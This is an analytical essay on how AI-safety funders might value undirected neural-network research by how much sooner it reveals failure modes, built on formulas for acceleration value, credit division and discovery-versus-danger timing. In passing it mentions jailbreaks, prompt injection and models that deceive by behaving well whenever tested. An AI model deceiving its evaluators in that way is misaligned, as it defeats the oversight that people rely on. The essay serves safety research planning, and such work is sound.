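# Valuing undirected neural-network research by how much sooner it reveals AI failure modes

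## The funding question and the research it concerns

A neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers set during training rather than from instructions people write. Today's chatbots and image generators are neural networks. Some researchers study these networks to learn how they work, whatever use the findings may have. Others start with a danger, such as a model that deceives its users, and look for signs of it or a defence against it. Governments and philanthropies that worry about AI pay for both kinds of research, and money granted to one is not available to the other. The value of curiosity-led research to these funders depends largely on how much sooner it reveals a danger and whether the time gained falls before the danger arrives.

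### How developers train a network

Training has four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set out. The architecture is a chain of simple arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. The data are examples, which for a language model means an enormous body of text. The task is a score for how badly the network does on those examples, such as how badly it predicts the next piece of a sentence. The learning rule then changes the weights to improve the score. In its simplest form it is

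new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where the gradient shows, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight went up a little, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats the step millions of times, over billions of weights and trillions of pieces of text. The people in charge control only a few dials, as UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts it. They choose the architecture, the data and the settings of the learning rule.

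Nobody writes rules telling a neural network how to be polite or do sums. The code specifies how to multiply and adjust the weights, so a helpful model and a dangerous one can have identical code and differ in their weights. According to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it used a method built from Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, in that developers set the conditions for growth but cannot foresee the exact structure.

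Researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a neural network, which is why Simon and colleagues call the obstacle "not opacity, but complexity". Researchers lack a way to use those billions of numbers to predict what the network will do.

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which an AI system behaves harmfully or not as intended, so a single wrong answer does not qualify. One example is a jailbreak, a form of words that reliably gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Training allows many failure modes because infinitely many functions fit the training examples but differ on other inputs.

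### Undirected and threat-directed research

Undirected research studies how neural networks learn and compute, without aiming to test for a particular danger. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Earlier researchers had noticed that the points for the twelve months form a circle, and a recent example of undirected research, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026), explains why.

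The team started from how often two words appear near each other in text. For months, this depends almost entirely on the gap between them, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these figures, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The basic components of any such table (its eigenvectors) are sine and cosine waves, and simple word models store the strongest components. The strongest pair makes one full wave per year, so month m sits at the point (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), and the twelve points trace a circle. The circle survived even when the team removed the counts for every pair of months, because words like "ski" and "beach" also contain information about the season.

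The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, supported this work through a collaboration on the physics of learning. Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025) describes the collaboration's aim as finding the scientific principles of learning that underlie modern AI, and does not mention danger. Karkada and colleagues wrote in their impact statement that they saw no social consequences they needed to highlight. In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the argument to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They predicted how a simple word model would arrange the 24 major and minor chords of Bach's chorales, and the prediction matched with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. For objects in the night sky, the similarity was 0.55. So far, no AI failure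 mode follows from this work.

Threat-directed research starts from a specific way AI could cause harm and looks for it or for a defence against it. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a network, so a successful applicant might use much the same mathematics as the people who study months, but the work is threat-directed because it begins with deception. Other threat-directed calls have little to do with the insides of networks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the industry body's fund asked for proposals under headings such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and one of the 11 grantees was a Caltech project to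 detect biological threats with AI.

The two soon become hard to tell apart. Surya Ganguli of Stanford directs the Simons Foundation's collaboration. He and a Stanford colleague, Eva Silverstein, also hold a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in 2025 to help keep AI systems acting as people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the work. Current learning rules produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a rule whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays for testing the rule at meaningful scale and finding out whether its predictability lets developers steer a run away from misaligned solutions. A physicist could study all of this out of curiosity, even though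 the funder's purpose is safety.

Ngo argues in *defining alignment research*, an online essay, that the effects of research rarely settle whether it counts as alignment research, because important findings tend to connect fields in ways that become clear only later, and safety researchers disagree about which effects are good. A commenter proposed going by the researcher's goals instead. Ngo replied that someone could read every paper by Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, without learning how far safety drove the work and how far fascination did. The commenter answered that funders, at least, should judge whether a proposal looks useful for alignment, not the intentions behind it.

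A funder knows why it picked a project, so "undirected" and "threat-directed" describe the funder's choice rather than the experiments. If reviewers picked Silverstein and Ganguli's proposal because knowing where training will end up is useful in general, they funded undirected research from a safety budget. If they picked it to prevent one particular kind of misbehaviour, the same experiments count as threat-directed.

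Government statisticians classify research in a similar way. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring research spending, groups projects by the expected use of their results and allows for projects that fit more than one category. Its category "oriented basic research" covers work that has no specific intended use but that people expect to help with current or future problems. Much of the undirected research that a safety funder would consider belongs there. The work on the circle of months looks closer to what the manual calls pure basic research.

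### The safety case for general understanding

The argument for funding research that targets no specific danger begins with the limits of testing. Two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers differently, and they may behave differently on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) concludes that standard tests cannot assure the safety of widely used, generally intelligent systems. Testing is harder still if a model may be deceptive. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is clearly unreliable.

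Researchers also tend to explain failures late. They may decide that a model had learned a brittle shortcut, for example, only after it breaks down in a new setting. UK AISI wants theories that could have predicted the breakdown, since a developer who can forecast harmful behaviour during training can intervene before the run is finished. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws a parallel with steam engines, which people built before they had the science needed to prevent disasters. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine to make a different point, that it prompted thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. They also expect theory to help interpretability directly. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and a theory of training could establish when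 that is true.

One objection is that capable people have worked on a theory of deep learning for decades without producing one. Simon and colleagues reply that the field now has many more researchers and far richer systems to measure. A second objection is that the systems researchers can explain are much simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories are useful before a complete one exists. A third is that AI may understand itself before people do. They expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and add that anyone overseeing AI will need a theory that humans can read. How well this last answer holds up depends on how fast AI takes over research.

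The partial theories are weaker evidence that the research helps with safety than that it is useful. Simon and colleagues cite laws relating a model's performance to its size and data, rules for carrying settings over from small models to large ones, improved learning rules, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. The first three mainly help developers train stronger models for less money. Only the tracing methods are clearly useful for finding out why a model misbehaves. Ngo, who favours a scientific approach to alignment, similarly expects most research on learning rules to yield better learning rules but little insight into the models themselves.

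### What "eventually" leaves open

Suppose that threat-directed research would eventually find most failure modes on its own. This is reasonable for failures that do visible harm, since people who search many systems for a particular harm for years will probably find it. The assumption is limited to "most" because it is less safe for deception, where a model that behaves well whenever someone tests it leaves researchers little to find.

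The premise seems to leave undirected research with few unique discoveries, meaning findings that nobody else would have made in time to matter. The rest of its value is acceleration value, the worth of having a finding earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. But the premise includes no date more specific than "eventually", so a funder cannot tell whether this value is large or close to nothing.

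Suppose undirected research exposes a failure mode in 2028, and threat-directed research would have exposed it in 2031. If AI systems become able to do serious harm through that failure in 2040, the three years probably matter little, because either discovery leaves time to build a defence. If they become able to do it in 2030, the later discovery comes after the damage has begun. Threat-directed research "eventually" succeeds in both cases, but in the second the 2028 finding is a unique discovery, since nobody else would have made it in time. Without an assumption about when the danger arrives, then, the premise does not even show that unique discoveries are rare.

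Even if published forecasts are correct, researchers could come to understand advanced AI systems some years after those systems arrive. Amodei was ready to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but wrote in the same essay that extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning to settle their list of open questions in the next decade. Both timelines for understanding are informed guesses.

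### The next sum of money

A safety funder is deciding where its next sum of money should go, not whether undirected research should exist. Universities and the Simons Foundation already support this research, and it would continue even if the safety funder gave it nothing.

Grants are modest and hard to win. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI offered one- to three-year grants in two tiers, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to $5 million. The Alignment Project's first round funded 60 of more than 800 applications, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. One budget can fund both kinds of research. The project list in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* includes a study of why an attack designed for one model also works on others,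 and an effort to formalise defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

The useful comparison is therefore between one more undirected project and one more threat-directed project, given everything that others already fund. A famous past discovery is of little help in making this comparison, because in a crowded field another undirected group might have made the same discovery a few months later. In that case, the extra grant's only contribution was to bring the discovery forward by those months.

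To make the comparison a funder has to estimate five things:

- The time gained is the interval between the actual discovery and the date on which others would have made it without the research in question. Nobody ever observes the second date.
- The danger date is the time at which AI systems become capable enough for a given failure mode to cause serious harm. It can differ a great deal from one failure mode to another. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon is not very dangerous until the model knows how to make one.
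- The repair lag, L, is the number of years it takes to turn knowledge of a failure mode into a working defence. If L is two years, a warning six months before the danger date comes too late for a full repair.
- The search aid, m, is the proportion by which undirected findings speed up threat-directed research. A project that never finds a failure mode itself may still show other researchers where to look.
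- The capability spillover, s, is the proportion by which a research programme speeds up the growth of AI capabilities and so brings the danger date closer. Silverstein and Ganguli's grant shows how this can happen: part of the plan is to test whether a change to the network's design makes training converge faster and improves performance.

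## Choosing the measure: the value of having a finding earlier

Prizes and citation counts reward findings that turn out to be important. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that importance is a poor guide to what a discoverer contributed. On his view a discovery brings information forward from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is that of having the information sooner. If the benefit is steady, this comes to

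acceleration value = benefit per year × time gained

Suppose a research group makes a finding that saves $10 million a year for a century, or $1 billion in all. If another group would have made the same finding six months later, the first group's work saved $5 million.

Bostrom discussed a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and did not. If little depends on having a proof this year rather than in ten years, the winner might have done more good by working on something else, however profound the theorem.

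He allowed that getting a result even slightly earlier can be very valuable if people use it immediately, either for a practical purpose or as a foundation for more theory. For theory, though, the further work must be both important and urgent. This condition is hard to meet because much undirected research leads first to other research. Even quick follow-up work, like that on the circle of months, is worth little to a safety funder unless some later work that depends on it has a deadline. The finding must also be what is holding up the next step. If a method for detecting deception needs two results, and one will not arrive until 2030, getting the other in 2027 instead of 2029 gains nothing.

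### The cost of changing direction

Bostrom suggested that philosophers and mathematicians could leave some eternal questions to more capable successors and work for now on making sure that such successors exist. This assumes that researchers can switch problems without becoming much less effective, but someone gifted at number theory may be ordinary at AI safety.

The evidence supports the objection. In a study of millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work, an effect they call the pivot penalty. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists respond to grants for specified topics, and found that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money. But the scientists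 who pursued these grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Switching costs affect what a funder gives up to get a finding earlier, not what the earlier finding is worth. If a safety funder turns down a physicist who studies learning rules, the physicist is unlikely to start looking for deceptive models. The money will probably go to another applicant who already looks for them, and a funder that chooses between people in this way avoids most of the switching costs.

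### What one more dollar buys

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, expressed the idea of earlier discovery as a formula. He wrote it for problems such as nuclear fusion, where people cannot say even roughly how much work remains.

In the model, researchers have the solution to a problem once total spending reaches a threshold, and they have nothing before then. Other funders will spend R(n) dollars in year n. An extra dollar today keeps total spending one dollar ahead of schedule from then on. If the total would have reached the threshold in year n, it now does so 1/R(n) years earlier, which is the time other funders take to spend one dollar that year. If having the solution for a year is worth B(n), the extra dollar is worth B(n)/R(n).

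With spending at $5 billion a year, a dollar brings the solution forward by about six thousandths of a second. If the solution is worth $1,000 billion a year, having it that much sooner is worth $200.

The $200 assumes that the solution arrives while spending is still at today's level. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so the next step is to average over the possible years:

expected value of a dollar = sum over all years n of p(n) × B(n)/R(n)

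where p(n) is the chance that the solution arrives in year n. To estimate these chances, Cotton-Barratt needed an assumption about difficulty. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* proposes that when people are unsure even of the order of magnitude, they should treat every doubling of total spending as equally likely to bring success, up to some limit. If there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, the first tenfold increase accounts for 25 percentage points and the second for the other 25.

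Suppose that yearly spending has long grown at a steady rate f. Total spending then grows at the same rate, so each doubling takes the same number of years and the chance of success is the same every year, at about p × f / ln(y/z). Here z is total spending so far, y is the limit, p is the chance of success before the limit, and ln is the natural logarithm. Meanwhile R(n) grows, so a dollar given today buys less and less time the later the solution comes. If B is the same every year, the sum becomes

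(B / R(0)) × (p × f / ln(y/z)) × (1 + 1/(1+f) + 1/(1+f)² + …)

The series in the last bracket adds up to roughly 1/f, which cancels the f in the middle. Faster growth brings the solution closer but makes today's dollar a smaller part of the effort that reaches it. What remains is

expected value of a dollar ≈ pB / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

For fusion, Cotton-Barratt put in these rough guesses:

- B, the benefit of having the solution for one year, is $1,000 billion.
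- R(0), current spending per year, is $5 billion.
- y/z, the size of the limit compared with spending so far, is 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6.
- p, the chance of success before total spending reaches the limit, is 0.5.

The result is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit for each dollar spent. He took this as a sign that the world may be spending much too little on fusion and that a more careful calculation could be worthwhile.

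The hardest quantity to guess, y/z, has the least effect, because the formula uses only its logarithm. If y/z is 10, the answer is about $43, and if it is 1,000, the answer is about $14. A hundredfold disagreement about difficulty therefore changes the value only threefold. An error in B or R(0) makes the answer wrong by the same factor.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Other funders do not change their plans in response to the extra dollar. In practice a grant may attract more money to a field or lead others to put in less.
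- The solution arrives all at once.
- What the solution is worth in a given year does not depend on how long people have had it.
- Spending on the problem keeps growing at a constant rate.
- Every doubling of total spending up to the limit is equally likely to bring success.
- A year of having the solution is worth the same in today's money whenever that year falls. This is plausible if the benefit grows with the economy.

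Cotton-Barratt thought the assumptions would usually make the answer wrong by a factor of no more than two or three. He also worked out the benefit of freeing money that others would have spent on a problem if it hadn't been solved sooner, and judged that this would rarely change the total by more than a factor of two.

His calculation gives a different result for a funder that pays for all the work on a problem. Such a funder can spend a dollar now or invest it for a year and spend it then. Spending now buys a chance of p / (z × ln(y/z)) of having the solution a year early, while waiting earns interest at a rate i. The two options are equally good when total spending z reaches pB / (i × ln(y/z)). With 3% interest and an even chance (p = 0.5) of success before spending grows a thousandfold (y/z = 1,000), that is a little over twice the yearly benefit B. Few funders of undirected research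 pay for all the work, because others fund it too.

The model fits failure modes less well than it fits fusion, because the benefit of knowing about a failure mode isn't constant. It may be close to zero for years and then become very large as the danger date approaches. Global Priorities Project also notes that the model's assumption about difficulty breaks down when people know a slow but certain way to solve a problem and are unsure only whether there is a quicker one. This is the situation if threat-directed research would eventually find most failure modes. Much of the probability of discovery then falls at the point where the slow search finishes, and the value of undirected research depends on its chance of finding the failure modes before then.

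Undirected spending is also harder to count because it doesn't target a particular failure mode. For spending aimed at something else, Cotton-Barratt advises counting whatever fraction seems useful for the problem being considered. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar of undirected research does as much as five cents of threat-directed research on each of 30 equally important and equally neglected failure modes. It is then worth the same as $1.50 of threat-directed research on one of them. If it helps with only ten, it is worth 50 cents. In this model, the case for undirected research therefore depends on how many failure modes it helps with, so a funder should be wary of judging a project by its usefulness against just one.

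### A head start and a faster pace

In Cotton-Barratt's analysis, a dollar brings one solution forward once. A new theory or tool may seem to do more, by speeding up all later work. The philosopher Toby Ord separates these effects in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value that humanity achieves per year as a curve over time, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An advancement shifts the curve to the left by a fixed amount, so that humanity reaches every later stage, for example, a year sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve, so that the lead keeps growing. Humanity might do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

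If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, the gains are roughly

advancement: (value per year at the end − value per year now) × years advanced

speed-up: (value per year at the end − average value per year) × (1 − 1/γ) × length of the future

where γ is 1.01 for a speed-up of 1%. Only the speed-up is worth more if the future is longer, and over a long future the difference is enormous. Advocates of undirected research may therefore be tempted to describe its results as speed-ups.

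Ord doubts that many apparent speed-ups are real, because introducing an improvement that someone else would have introduced later is only an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. Similarly, he says scientific discoveries usually bring a temporary benefit, because someone else would have made them eventually.

The same reasoning applies to research tools. Suppose a new method lets researchers find failure modes 10% faster, and another group would otherwise have published it three years later. Over those three years, the field gets 0.3 years (between three and four months) ahead of where it would have been. The lead then stops growing, because everyone would have had the method by then anyway. A funder that credited the first group with making the field 10% faster forever would greatly overvalue the grant.

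Even a true advancement can do harm. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers a case where all kinds of progress happen a year sooner and so does humanity's end, perhaps because progress leads to a technology that destroys it. Humanity then loses a year at its present quality of life and gets nothing in return. Ord does not say whether the end date is more likely to move or stay fixed. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, a 10% chance that it stays fixed would be enough for the advance to break even on average.

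His solution is to advance some kinds of progress relative to others. For AI safety, this means a finding has to arrive earlier relative to the danger as well as earlier on the calendar. If a research programme reveals a failure mode a year earlier but also makes it dangerous a year earlier, developers have no more time to build a defence than before.

Ord estimates that if humanity could last a million years, advancing all progress by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving near-term risks by one part in a million. The small reduction in risk seems much easier to achieve. So although knowing sooner how neural networks work may be good in itself, for a safety funder, using that knowledge to prevent harm probably matters far more.

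### Dividing credit for a discovery

Several groups are often close to the same finding, and credit can be divided in different ways. The essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses "impact" for an idea's influence on later work and "value" for the difference the discoverer made. Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The discovery had a huge impact, but without Scheele the world would have waited only about two more years for it. The essay contrasts Scheele with Richard Montague, who used tools from logic to transform the study of meaning in language. Few other people were likely to try this soon, so his work may have had more value than its fame suggests.

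One reply to the essay questions its claim that the second group's work is wasted. A group that has nearly made a discovery understands it at once and can start building on it. For failure modes, this could shorten the repair lag L, because a defence may come sooner if several teams already understand the problem. Another reply says that total impact is usually the more useful quantity, and that the main lesson from looking at value is to prefer neglected areas to crowded ones. But a funder choosing between grants needs that lesson in numbers, which impact alone does not provide.

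John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked readers of an online forum for discoveries that, unlike oxygen, nobody else was close to making. His own tentative examples included Claude Shannon's theory of information and penicillin. The nearest work to Shannon's was about 20 years older and lacked the main ideas. People had noticed that mould kills bacteria some 30 years before penicillin, but Wentworth found no sign that anyone had investigated it as a medicine.

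Such cases are hard to confirm because, as one reader pointed out, a rival who was a year behind may never have published. Gregor Mendel may have brought genetics forward very little, even though decades passed before several other scientists independently rediscovered his laws of heredity, because nobody made much use of his work in the meantime. Another reader nominated singular learning theory, the mathematics that Hoogland wants to apply to AI safety. Others disagreed about how much it adds to the simpler idea that training favours broad regions of good solutions. Even if it adds a great deal, that doesn't show how long other people would have taken to develop it.

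Long leads matter because a few of them can account for most of the average time gained. If nine discoveries each arrive six months early and a tenth arrives 20 years early, the tenth accounts for more than 80% of the total. A funder that looked only at typical projects would miss most of the benefit. But a list of famous successes does not show how often unusual projects succeed. Records of independent rediscovery are better evidence of that.

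The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is another way to divide credit. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, so removing either of them would have changed little. Each has a counterfactual value of roughly zero, which seems odd given how valuable calculus was, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

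Suppose team A would find a failure mode in 2028, team B in 2029 and team C in 2031, and without them nobody would find it until 2034. Together they bring the finding forward by six years.

| Team | Would find it in | Counterfactual value | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 year | 3 years |
| B | 2029 | 0 years | 2 years |
| C | 2031 | 0 years | 1 year |
| Total | | 1 year | 6 years |

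Any of the teams could have supplied the three years between 2031 and 2034, so each gets one year. Only A and B could have supplied the two years between 2029 and 2031, so they get one each. A alone gets the year between 2028 and 2029.

Shapley shares always add up to the total, which helps when people decide together. For example, 20 people could each work alone and produce 10 units, or they could all join a project that needs every one of them and produces 100 units in total. Each person's counterfactual value in the project is 100, so people who go by counterfactual value will all join, and together they will produce 100 units instead of 200. Shapley shares would correctly lead them to work alone, because each person's share of the project is only 5 units, less than the 10 they could produce by themselves.

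The Shapley value can mislead when other people's decisions are already fixed. Suppose a project worth 15 units needs two grants, and one funder has irrevocably paid for one of them. A second funder can complete the project or spend the same money on a separate one worth 10 units. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, so the second funder gets only 7.5 units for completing the first project. This makes the separate project look better, even though choosing it leaves the world 5 units worse off. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the irrevocable payment should be treated as part of the background, which gives the second funder the full 15 units and matches the counterfactual value.

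A safety funder deciding on its next grant should therefore use counterfactual value, which is what it expects to happen with the grant minus what it expects without it. The decision can change only this difference. If team A is asking for money and teams B and C will continue regardless, refusing A delays the finding by one year, not by A's Shapley share of three years. Shapley shares are more useful when several funders are planning together or splitting costs, or when one funder is so large that others adjust to its habits.

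The funder also has to make the comparison before it knows who will succeed. In the table, team B adds nothing because A is certain to reach the finding first. If A instead has a 40% chance of failing completely, B's grant brings the finding forward from 2031 to 2029 in those cases, an average gain of 0.8 years. A funder that supports several teams should value them together as well as one at a time. If A is certain to succeed, dropping only A delays the finding by one year and dropping only B causes no delay, but dropping both delays it by three years.

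## Setting the time gained against the growth of capabilities

Whether an earlier finding comes in time depends on the danger date. Nobody knows that date, or when researchers will find a given failure mode, so a funder has to work with probabilities. A small model can quantify these probabilities, though its rates are illustrative guesses.

### A race between discovery and danger

Suppose threat-directed research has the same chance of finding a failure mode in each week that the failure mode remains undiscovered. With a discovery rate of d = 0.5 per year, this research takes two years on average (1/d) and has a 39% chance of succeeding in the first year. Undirected research finds the same failure mode at rate u, and the danger date arrives at the capability rate c. With u = 0.1 and c = 0.25, undirected research alone would take ten years on average, and the danger date is four years away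 on average.

Consider threat-directed research on its own. At any moment the chance of a discovery is proportional to d and the chance that the danger arrives is proportional to c. Neither rate ever changes, so the chance that the discovery comes first is its share of the total:

chance of finding the failure mode in time = d / (d + c)

An integral gives the same answer. The probability density of a discovery at time t is d × exp(−dt), and the probability that the danger has not yet arrived is exp(−ct). Their product, integrated over all t ≥ 0, is d/(d + c).

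If undirected research is also under way and the two searches are independent, together they find the failure mode at rate d + u, and the chance becomes (d + u)/(d + u + c). To get the gain, subtract the first chance from the second. Over a common denominator the top line is (d + u)(d + c) − d(d + u + c), in which everything cancels except uc:

gain = uc / ((d + c)(d + u + c))

With the illustrative rates, the chance of finding the failure mode before the danger date rises from 66.7% to 70.6%, so researchers would find about four more of every 100 such failure modes in time.

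Threat-directed research would still find the failure mode eventually. The chance that it has not found it after ten years is below 1% and keeps falling. The 3.9 points come entirely from cases in which it finds the failure mode too late.

The gain can also be written as a product:

gain = u/(d + u + c) × c/(d + c)

The left-hand fraction, 11.8%, is the chance that undirected research makes the discovery before threat-directed research does and before the danger arrives. The right-hand fraction, one third, is the chance that the danger would then have arrived before threat-directed research made the discovery. In the other two-thirds of cases where undirected research comes first, threat-directed research would still have been in time, so only one third are unique discoveries. Undirected research shortens the average wait for a discovery from 24 months to 20, but a funder can't tell from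 those four months alone how often the discovery would otherwise have come too late.

The formula gives no special weight to undirected research. Raising d by 0.1 would do exactly as much good as adding u = 0.1, so the choice between them depends on the resources each would require.

### Near and distant dangers

The gain depends on c. It is small when the danger is far off, grows as the danger gets closer, and then shrinks again.

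| c | Average wait for the danger | Found in time without undirected research | Found in time with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 96.2% | 96.8% | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 83.3% | 85.7% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 66.7% | 70.6% | 3.9 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 years | 47.6% | 52.2% | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 1.1 years | 35.7% | 40.0% | 4.3 |
| 2.00 | 6 months | 20.0% | 23.1% | 3.1 |
| 5.00 | 2.4 months | 9.1% | 10.7% | 1.6 |

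Extra research helps most when it is uncertain whether a failure mode will be found before it becomes dangerous. If the danger is 50 years away, threat-directed research will almost certainly find the failure mode in time, and finding it earlier changes nothing. If the danger is ten weeks away, undirected research will probably also find it too late.

The peak is easy to locate by turning the formula upside down. One divided by the gain is (c + d(d + u)/c + 2d + u)/u, and only the first two terms in the bracket depend on c. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when

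c = √(d(d + u))

For d = 0.5 and u = 0.1, the gain is largest when the danger's rate is about 0.55, where it reaches 4.6 points. Undirected research therefore helps most when the danger develops about as fast as the research that could reveal it. A funder who expects threat-directed research to be slow (a low d) should expect undirected research to help most when the danger is fairly distant.

### Time to build a defence

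Because of the repair lag, a discovery has to come at least L years before the danger date to prevent the harm. With a constant c, the chance that the danger holds off for another L years after the discovery is exp(−cL), and this factor multiplies everything:

chance of a defence in time = exp(−cL) × (d + u)/(d + u + c)

No source measures L for AI failure modes, so this example assumes L is one year. With c = 0.25, the factor is 0.78. The chance of having a defence in time is then 51.9% without undirected research and 55.0% with it, so the research adds about 3.1 percentage points, down from 3.9.

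The lag reduces the gain most when the danger is close. At c = 2, it cuts the gain from 3.1 points to 0.4. The best value of c also drops, from about 0.55 to about 0.30, because a project now has to be a year ahead of the danger instead of a day.

If L were ten years, the gain at c = 0.25 would be about 0.3 points, and it would approach zero as L grew. In the extreme case, a discovery leads to no defence, so developers know about the failure in advance but it still happens. The one quick defence is to withhold the model or restrict who can use it, which can take days if the developer is willing. A shallower finding may therefore be worth more than a deeper one if only the shallower one persuades a company not to release a model.

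The calculation so far assumes that L is the same whoever makes the discovery, which may overstate the value of undirected research. A theorem about small networks might imply that a large model will misbehave, but someone has to confirm this in the large model before work on a defence can start. If defences take two years when they start from an undirected finding and one year otherwise, the gain falls from 3.1 points to 1.4. On the other hand, research that explains why a failure happens could make it quicker to fix. In the example, cutting L from a year to six months would add 6.9 points even with no undirected discoveries, more than twice the 3.1 points that those discoveries add.

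### Preparing for the danger that comes early

The model spreads the danger date over many possible years. At c = 0.1, the average wait is ten years, and there is a 39% chance that the danger arrives within five. Those cases supply 83% of the gain from undirected research (ignoring the repair lag), because in later cases threat-directed research has usually revealed the failure mode already.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. He compared safety work aimed at AI that comes soon, meaning roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that comes 20 to 70 years later than the time of writing. Most people then thought the later period much more likely. But if AI came soon, far fewer people would have worked on its safety by the time it arrived, so each extra piece of work would count for more. His formula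 was

value of work for "soon" / value of work for "later" = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

where p is the chance of facing that scenario, n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, and r is all the work people will have done on the problem by the time they need the answer. The r terms come from the assumption about difficulty behind his fusion estimate, under which an extra unit of work adds a chance of success proportional to 1/r.

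He collected guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to about 3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much if it prepared for AI coming soon rather than later, even though AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon.

That calculation leaves out that work done now may attract more work later. At the opposite extreme, if effort grows exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost decades later, the ratio becomes p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon), where h is the work people have done so far. The median guess for h(later)/h(soon) was 3. This gives a ratio of 0.66, which makes work for the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between these extremes, and weakly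 favoured more work on early scenarios.

The guesses are now of historical interest, and they were uncertain even when they were made. Only five to eight people guessed at each quantity. Combining the lowest guesses for the first formula gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. The reason for weighting early danger more heavily than its probability alone would suggest still holds.

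Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) qualifies that reason, especially for funders. Longer timelines leave more time for money, staff and knowledge to grow, and a slower transition gives institutions more warning. The note concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do most good if fully automated AI research is two to ten years away. Within that range, people who can work on the problem now should favour shorter timelines, while funders should favour longer ones, because it is hard to spend a large sum well in a year or two, before new projects can grow and new researchers can learn. An undirected research group that needs three years to hire and train people adds nothing to u in the first year.

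### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes. METR gives a model many tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result of each.

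The time horizon has been doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By May 2026 the strongest models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but judgement lagged behind. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

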